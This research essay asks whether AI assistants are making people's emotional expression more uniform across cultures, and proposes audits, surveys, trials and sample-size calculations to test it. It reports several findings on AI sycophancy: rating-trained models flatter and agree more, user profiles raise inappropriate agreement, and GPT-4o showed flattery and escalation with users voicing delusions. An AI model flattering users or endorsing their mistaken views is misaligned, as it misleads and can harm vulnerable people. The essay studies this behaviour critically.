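Research on supportive replies gives assistants some reason to ask users what emotional tone they prefer. In *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, 51 people judged unemotional, moderate and deeply emotional replies in 12 everyday situations. They often valued deep empathy but preferred moderation in some situations, and gender did not reliably predict their preferences. Petrova (2026), in *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use*, reports on an experiment in which 394 American and 401 Chinese participants read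 conversations about mental health. Emojis lowered the Americans' ratings of the information but hardly changed the Chinese participants' ratings. Many of the Chinese ratings were already near the top of the scale, so the study could have missed small differences. Participants in both studies judged sample replies rather than seeking help with their own problems.

People also seem to prefer telling an assistant what they want to having it guess. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of personalization at an average of 74.2 out of 100 when it relied on what they had deliberately stated or rated, and 52.5 when the system inferred their preferences, for example from demographics or past chats. But if the assistant asks what people want in every conversation, the question soon becomes another script, and someone who hates to ask for comfort may choose advice instead. The assistant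 would need to detect when the answer no longer fits.

When editing, an assistant could leave the emotional tone alone unless the user asks for a change. If the driver wants the spelling corrected in a furious message, the message should stay furious. Telling the model to make only small changes may not be enough, since models removed many of the pronouns from student essays even when researchers asked for minimal edits. An app could mark changes of tone separately from corrections, so he could reject "The comment was deeply hurtful" and keep his original "You embarrassed me."

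For new messages, the assistant could offer several drafts that differ in directness and warmth, much as Zhang, Milli and colleagues had a model write four answers at once. The teacher might see a polite note that omits the joke, one that says she was hurt, and one that teases the cousin back. The drafts need to differ in how they handle the feeling, because three versions that all disclose it would give her little choice. Reading several drafts takes time, and many people may just send the first one, so the app should vary the order.

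Users could also set a style once. Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions, written two years earlier, of how they wanted AI to behave, and 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences. But few people customize their chatbots, so most would keep the default if the setting were hidden in a menu. The setting should also allow different styles for different recipients, because someone may be blunt with family and formal at work.

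A company might be able to make such a setting reliable with a method from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*. They found patterns of activity inside two small models that correspond to 26 emotion categories, and could shift the emotional tone of a model's text by strengthening those patterns. A tone control built this way would affect how a draft sounds, but not necessarily whether it reveals the hurt.

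### Where the aims conflict

A design that respects cultural differences can still stereotype people. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn against treating their national comparisons as a template for how AI should behave, because class, region, generation and migration also shape emotional expression. Amat-Lefort and colleagues found that socioeconomic status was the strongest predictor of whether people viewed AI emotional support positively. To guard against stereotyping, *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) required variation within every culture in its instructions for creating fictional patients. But it did not match reviewers to the cultures they reviewed, and it acknowledges that members of those communities still need to check the results.

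Stereotyping can also hide convergence. Suppose the assistant takes the reserved culture's norm to be 1 instead of 2 and the expressive culture's to be 5 instead of 4. If it moves halfway from its default of 3.4 toward these exaggerated norms, the two cultures settle at 2.2 and 4.2. The gap is still 2 points, which hides the fact that both cultures have shifted and the people within each have become more alike.

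Adapting to a person can reinforce habits that hurt them. If someone broods over every slight, an assistant that adapts to them may dwell on the slights too. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. In *PRISM-X*, the models trained on people's ratings also flattered and agreed more, and presented themselves more as friends. An assistant should ideally adapt its manner but not its judgment. For example, it should tell a blunt man bluntly that he is being unfair to his cousin. The profile result suggests that current models have trouble adapting their manner without also changing their judgment.

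Some replies should vary little. Sorensen and colleagues note that random variation is undesirable where a model's behavior needs tight control. If a user hints at suicide, the assistant should always take it seriously, ask about immediate danger and point to local emergency help, though its tone can be plain or tender. Matching a user's restraint is risky here, because a reserved person may mention despair in the same tone they would use to mention a bad night's sleep. But if ordinary grief also triggers the safety reply, mourners everywhere will get the same response.

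Companies also have a commercial reason to make the default warm. In *PRISM-X*, people gave higher ratings to more sycophantic and more friend-like conversations, even after the researchers accounted for length. A company that trains its assistant on quick ratings could therefore make it warmer without intending to. Written grading criteria can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues picked values they thought likely to encourage sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony, and trained a small model with AI judges. Emphasizing these values in the grading criteria produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them.

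But the best predictor of high ratings in *PRISM-X* was how specific the replies were. The man who lost his job may rate an assistant higher for a workable plan to cover this month's rent than for praise of his courage.

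## How a population shift could be detected

The need for designs like these depends partly on whether people's emotional habits are converging, which no existing survey or archive seems to track. A monitoring program would have to follow how assistants respond to emotion, how people express it without an assistant's help, and how people say they handle it. If people became more alike while moving away from the assistants' style, assistants would be an unlikely cause.

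| Layer | What to measure | Baseline from before 2022 | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of assistants | How replies to fixed emotional prompts handle the feeling | None for assistants, but people's old replies to similar problems survive | Apps behave differently from the versions researchers usually test |
| Unassisted speech and writing | How people comfort, complain and apologize | Podcasts since 2017, older letters and forum posts | Hidden help from AI |
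| Survey panels | Display rules, reappraisal, suppression, and whom people turn to | Surveys of 23 and 32 countries published in 2008 | Everything else that has changed since then |

### Auditing the assistants

An audit would send the same prompts to every major assistant several times a year. One prompt might describe a cousin's cruel joke, and another a father's recent death. Native speakers should write the prompts, because a translated prompt can sound foreign and get a foreign-sounding answer. Auditors would also need to check how many times to repeat each prompt to get stable results, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues did.

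A warmth score alone could miss what matters for emotion norms. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) offers a better measure by labeling the tactics in each reply. Six models from three families mostly followed one template of paraphrasing the person's problem and validating the feeling, then alternating between giving advice and relating it to the person's situation. An audit could track how often replies in Japanese or Arabic follow the same sequence.

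Researchers have already measured some trends in AI models' style. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested 100 models on 100 prompts for relationship-seeking, which includes joking, simulating emotion and showing a personal interest in the user. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year between 2023 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that emotional style also shifted across four versions of one model family, and that all four had a more positive baseline mood than people do.

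Whether an audit finds a change can depend on the measure it uses. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the warmth had gone. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in measured empathy between the model generations. Either users were reacting to something other than empathy, or the scores did not capture the change they noticed. Auditors should therefore also ask people in each country to judge the replies.

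Hardly anyone used an AI assistant before ChatGPT, so the natural baseline is what people wrote to one another in advice columns and forums before then. Comparing those answers with assistants' replies to the same problems would also show whether assistants give a narrower range of answers than people do.

The largest practical difficulty is testing what users actually encounter. To do this in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) copied messages into the ChatGPT app by hand. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half in the app and half through the programming interface that researchers normally use, with another model playing a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as flattery and escalation, through the programming interface as in the app. In the app, it referred users to outside help 40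 times as often. For GPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction.

The same programming interface also reversed its behavior between two tests only two months apart. The exact ratios are uncertain because each combination of model and interface had just 14 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. Still, an audit that used only the programming interface could report a change in style that no user had experienced. Even testing through the app shows only the replies a new account gets, which may differ from those given to someone who has used the assistant for a year.

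### Recording people without their assistants

Unscripted speech is the best available record of habits people have internalized. The podcasts that Yakura and colleagues used to track the word "delve" contain 737,083 hours of conversation and go back to more than five years before ChatGPT's release. Researchers could search such recordings for moments when a guest mentions a loss, and have raters note whether the host validates the feeling, jokes or changes the subject.

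Podcasters perform for an audience, however, and the people who started shows in 2025 may differ from those who started in 2018. Following the same shows over time would help with the second problem. Recordings of family dinners would be more relevant than podcasts, but few exist from before 2022. Schools and exam boards may have kept handwritten essays, and routine ones about a summer holiday could be useful because they weren't written to impress an audience.

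Text from the web is much easier to collect and can be tracked on a large scale. For the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web, made between January 2021 and July 2026. A detector scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and they counted pages that scored at least 0.2.

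In July 2026, 10% of web pages showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Many of the other pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages in a snapshot carry a publication date, and those pages may not be typical. In samples from 2026, about 10% of .com pages and about 1% of .edu or .gov pages showed signs of AI.

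The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably by mistake. It agreed with a stronger commercial detector from the same company on 96% of pages. Because most pages are human-written, even two detectors flagging pages at random, at the same rates, would often agree. The agreement statistic Pew reports implies that they would have done so on about 90% of pages.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, gives a much higher figure. It sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected statistically for false alarms and missed AI text. It estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 27.5% among the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% among the most central ones.

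If 24% of Pew's pages also contained AI text, and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would have to miss about 60% of the AI pages to flag only 10% overall. That miss rate seems high, so differences in which pages the studies counted probably explain some of the gap. Including other languages doesn't explain the gap, since AI text is more common on English pages.

### Why web text is a poor measure of people

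A researcher who measured emotion on the web would partly be measuring assistants. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* describes a study by Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University. It estimated that AI had written all or part of 35% of new English websites by mid-2025, and that AI text scored 107% higher than human text on positive sentiment. Take an average score of 1 for human text and leave it unchanged. If 35% of the text now scores 2.07, the overall average becomes:

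0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 2.07 ≈ 1.37

The web would look 37% more cheerful even though nobody had changed how they write. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI edits add emotional words even when a person wrote the first draft, so an author's name on a page doesn't show that the emotional words are the author's own.

Deleting the pages that a detector flags would create a different bias. Some people may have picked up an assistant's style so thoroughly that their own writing sets off the detector, and deleting their pages would leave them out of the data.

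Other people may be moving away from AI-like writing. Pew found that the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled on dated web pages between early 2023 and 2026, but it was less common in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Changing How You're Writing?* (2026) quotes a report in which Bestvater suggested that human writers might be avoiding such signs of AI. Newer models may also use the phrase less, and researchers can't easily distinguish the two explanations using web text.

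Tracking AI text on the web would still help researchers estimate how much contamination to expect in a given month. The Internet Archive is working with the sentiment study's team to track this text continuously.

### Asking people directly

Survey panels could repeat Matsumoto's questionnaire on display rules and standard questions about reappraisal and suppression. They should also ask whom people turn to for emotional support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, participants chose between a human stranger and an AI companion for a future conversation about a significant emotional experience. A national panel would need more options, including relatives, friends and nobody.

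The surveys published in 2008 provide a baseline for display rules and regulation. To use it, researchers would have to keep the original wording and recruit the same kinds of people, and also survey a sample of the whole population. But they couldn't attribute a change since 2008 to assistants, because smartphones, the pandemic and the spread of therapeutic language came in between. Yearly surveys from now on would narrow the list of possible causes.

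Survey questions about concrete situations would make people less likely to judge themselves only against their neighbors. A survey could describe a cousin's joke and ask which of four notes people would send in response, or whether they would rather phone and shout.

Respondents to online surveys can also have an assistant fill in the answers, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected their online workers of doing. If 10% of respondents did so and the assistant always gave the average answer, the standard deviation would fall by about 5% even if nobody's habits had changed. Interviews by phone or in person would reduce this risk.

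### How many people it would take

An average can move without people becoming more alike, so the panel has to estimate the spread of scores within each country and between countries. If scores follow a bell curve, the number of people needed in each of two waves is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)²

Here r is the new standard deviation divided by the old one, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a 10% fall, r is 0.9 and n is 7.84 / 0.0111, or about 700.

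| Fall in standard deviation | What could produce it | People per wave |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone moves a tenth of the way toward one style | About 700 |
| 3% | About 30% of people do | About 8,500 |
| 1% | About 10% of people do | About 78,000 |

The middle column assumes that the assistant's style is close to the population's average. The 10% in the last row is the share of American adults who told Pew that they use chatbots for emotional support. If only they changed, and only by a tenth, no ordinary survey would detect the shift.

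If researchers followed the same people and their scores in the two waves correlated at 0.7, they would need only about half as many people, or 360 to detect a 10% fall. If measurement error accounted for 30% of the original variance, a true fall of 10% would look like one of 7%, and the number needed would rise from 700 to about 1,500.

The limits of a response scale can also make people seem more alike than they are. If the average answer rises from 4 to 5.5 on a six-point scale, many people will answer 6 and the spread will shrink, even if people's real differences are as large as before. Questions need scales that extend high enough to record those differences after people become more expressive.

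When researchers measure differences between countries, their sample size is the number of countries, no matter how many people answer in each. With 32 countries whose averages correlated at 0.9 between survey waves, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about a fifth in the spread between countries. A fall of that size matches the narrowing in the earlier example of two cultures with fixed norms.

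### Designs that could identify a cause

Even a well-measured fall in variety wouldn't show that assistants caused it. The most common way to test this is to compare places or groups that gained access at different times. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) similarly compared courses where students could easily substitute AI for their own work with courses where they couldn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) used the sudden leak of an image generator as a natural experiment, when China had no domestic providers.

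For emotion, researchers would compare changes in spread. If the standard deviation fell from 1.00 to 0.92 where a feature launched early and from 1.00 to 0.97 where it hadn't arrived, the estimated effect would be a fall of 0.05. ChatGPT is now too widespread for this, but new features such as agents that send messages unprompted may reach some countries first. However, companies choose where to launch and might favor places where habits are already changing.

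Outages would test whether people have internalized an assistant's emotional style. Suppose the retired teacher in Osaka has sent frank, measured notes for a year with an assistant's help, and it stops working for an afternoon. If her messages return to cool politeness that afternoon, she was relying on the assistant for the style, but if they stay frank, she may have adopted it herself. Researchers would need each person's messages from before they used assistants, and would have to exclude anyone who switched to another assistant or waited until service returned. Outages are also too short to reveal slower changes.

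A sudden change in a model's personality affects millions of people who didn't ask for it. Researchers have studied the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mainly through what users said about it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared Japanese and English comments, and some in each language came from people who felt they had lost a companion. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracked reactions on Reddit around several releases. For GPT-5, the results from roughly the first nine days were similar to those from a longer period.

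These comments show that users were attached to a model, but not how they treat other people. A better study would compare users' unassisted messages to friends before and after such a switch. It would also need to record who went back to the old model, since some users found it in the settings.

Random assignment provides the clearest evidence about individuals. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied the same 2,028 British adults whose use of AI for emotional support the AI Security Institute reported. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a model, whose styles ranged from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. Participants talked with their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers created the versions by adjusting patterns of activity inside the model, so participants couldn't easily override the style with their own instructions.

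The warmer versions increased participants' reliance on the AI and their sadness when conversations ended. At first, participants found them more engaging than the colder versions by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. A test of emotional style could use a similar design, but it would need to measure how participants express feelings to other people, whereas this study mainly measured attachment and well-being.

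*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to that question. It assigned people to sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none, and those with an AI talked to it every other day for three weeks. The effect described in the title is a carryover into human relationships, but it doesn't show that participants adopted the AI's manner.

Neither trial was large enough to reliably detect a modest fall in variety. With about 400 people per version, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues would have had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 13% in the standard deviation. In the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people, but only 981 finished, or about 109 in each of nine conditions. The fall would have to be about 24% for them to have the same chance of detecting it.

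Trials of individuals also can't show whether a style spreads to people who don't use an assistant. To test this, researchers would have to assign assistants with different styles to whole schools or workplaces and then measure everyone there, including nonusers.

### What would count against the hypothesis

Researchers should commit to a prediction before they see the data. They could reasonably predict that, over five years, the spread of emotional habits will fall at least 3% more among people who often use assistants for personal messages than among similar people who rarely do, and that the heavy users will move toward the style recorded in the audits. Measuring the spread within the heavy-user group avoids the temporary rise in variety that partial adoption can cause.

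Equal falls in both groups would count against the hypothesis. So would a fall in which heavy users moved away from the assistants' style, or a result close to zero from a study precise enough to rule out a 3% fall. A study of 700 people per wave has about a one in eight chance of detecting a 3% fall, so failing to find one would be weak evidence against the hypothesis. Because the prediction compares two changes, testing it would take about 17,000 people per group in each wave, or roughly half that if researchers followed the same people across waves.

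Evidence against internalization would be easier to obtain. If a large version of the trial proposed earlier, with warm and reserved assistants, found no difference in how people later wrote to their friends, that would be strong evidence against the fourth premise. Whatever the trial found, the claim about cultures would fail if gaps between countries held steady as nearly everyone came to use assistants.

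### Who could do it, and what the law requires

Companies have the most data and could randomly vary their assistants' styles across millions of accounts. But they mostly see the text people write to or with an assistant, which reveals little about how they talk in person. Companies also have a commercial interest in the answer, and, as Kirgis and colleagues note, outsiders have to take their published analyses on trust.

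National statistical agencies can reach people who never use AI, and they are among the few organizations that could survey 17,000 people every year. They would have to keep the questions unchanged for a decade, which they are used to doing. Academic panels could test new questions faster and collect recordings, but they would struggle to survey that many people every year.

The most informative study would link all of these. Volunteers would let researchers connect their survey answers to their use of an assistant. People who volunteer may differ from those who refuse, though, and someone who hides their feelings from relatives may hide them from researchers too. Conversations about a divorce or a dying parent are also as private as medical records, and the relatives mentioned in them never agreed to take part. A company could instead calculate each country's average and spread itself, let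 an outside auditor check the code, and publish only those numbers, leaving out groups so small that their members could be identified.

China has unusually detailed rules on emotionally interactive AI. In February, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that a draft left unclear whether it covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final measures took effect on July 15. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction, and exclude work assistants, question-answering and customer service. Yet Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists customer service among the areas where such services show promise. It isn't obvious whether the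 rules cover a general assistant that someone confides in every night.

Providers must not cater excessively to users, make them emotionally dependent or damage their real relationships. They have to submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how many people use the service, their ages and how long they spend on it. This information would help a monitoring program, but none of the requirements Latham & Watkins lists concerns whether users are becoming more alike. The rules also bar content that violates "socialist core values," which could make services more uniform. Providers generally can't share conversations with third parties without the user's explicit consent, so outside researchers would depend on volunteers.

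The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering effects on a population. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include negative effects on society as a whole. A regulator could try to apply this requirement to emotion norms, but the Act doesn't mention them, and the regulator would first have to treat convergence as a harm.

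American state laws on companion chatbots focus on individual users. New York requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243 has similar requirements and, from July 2027, requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports will provide a statewide count of crisis referrals, but no information about changes in how other users express emotion, such as how they apologize.
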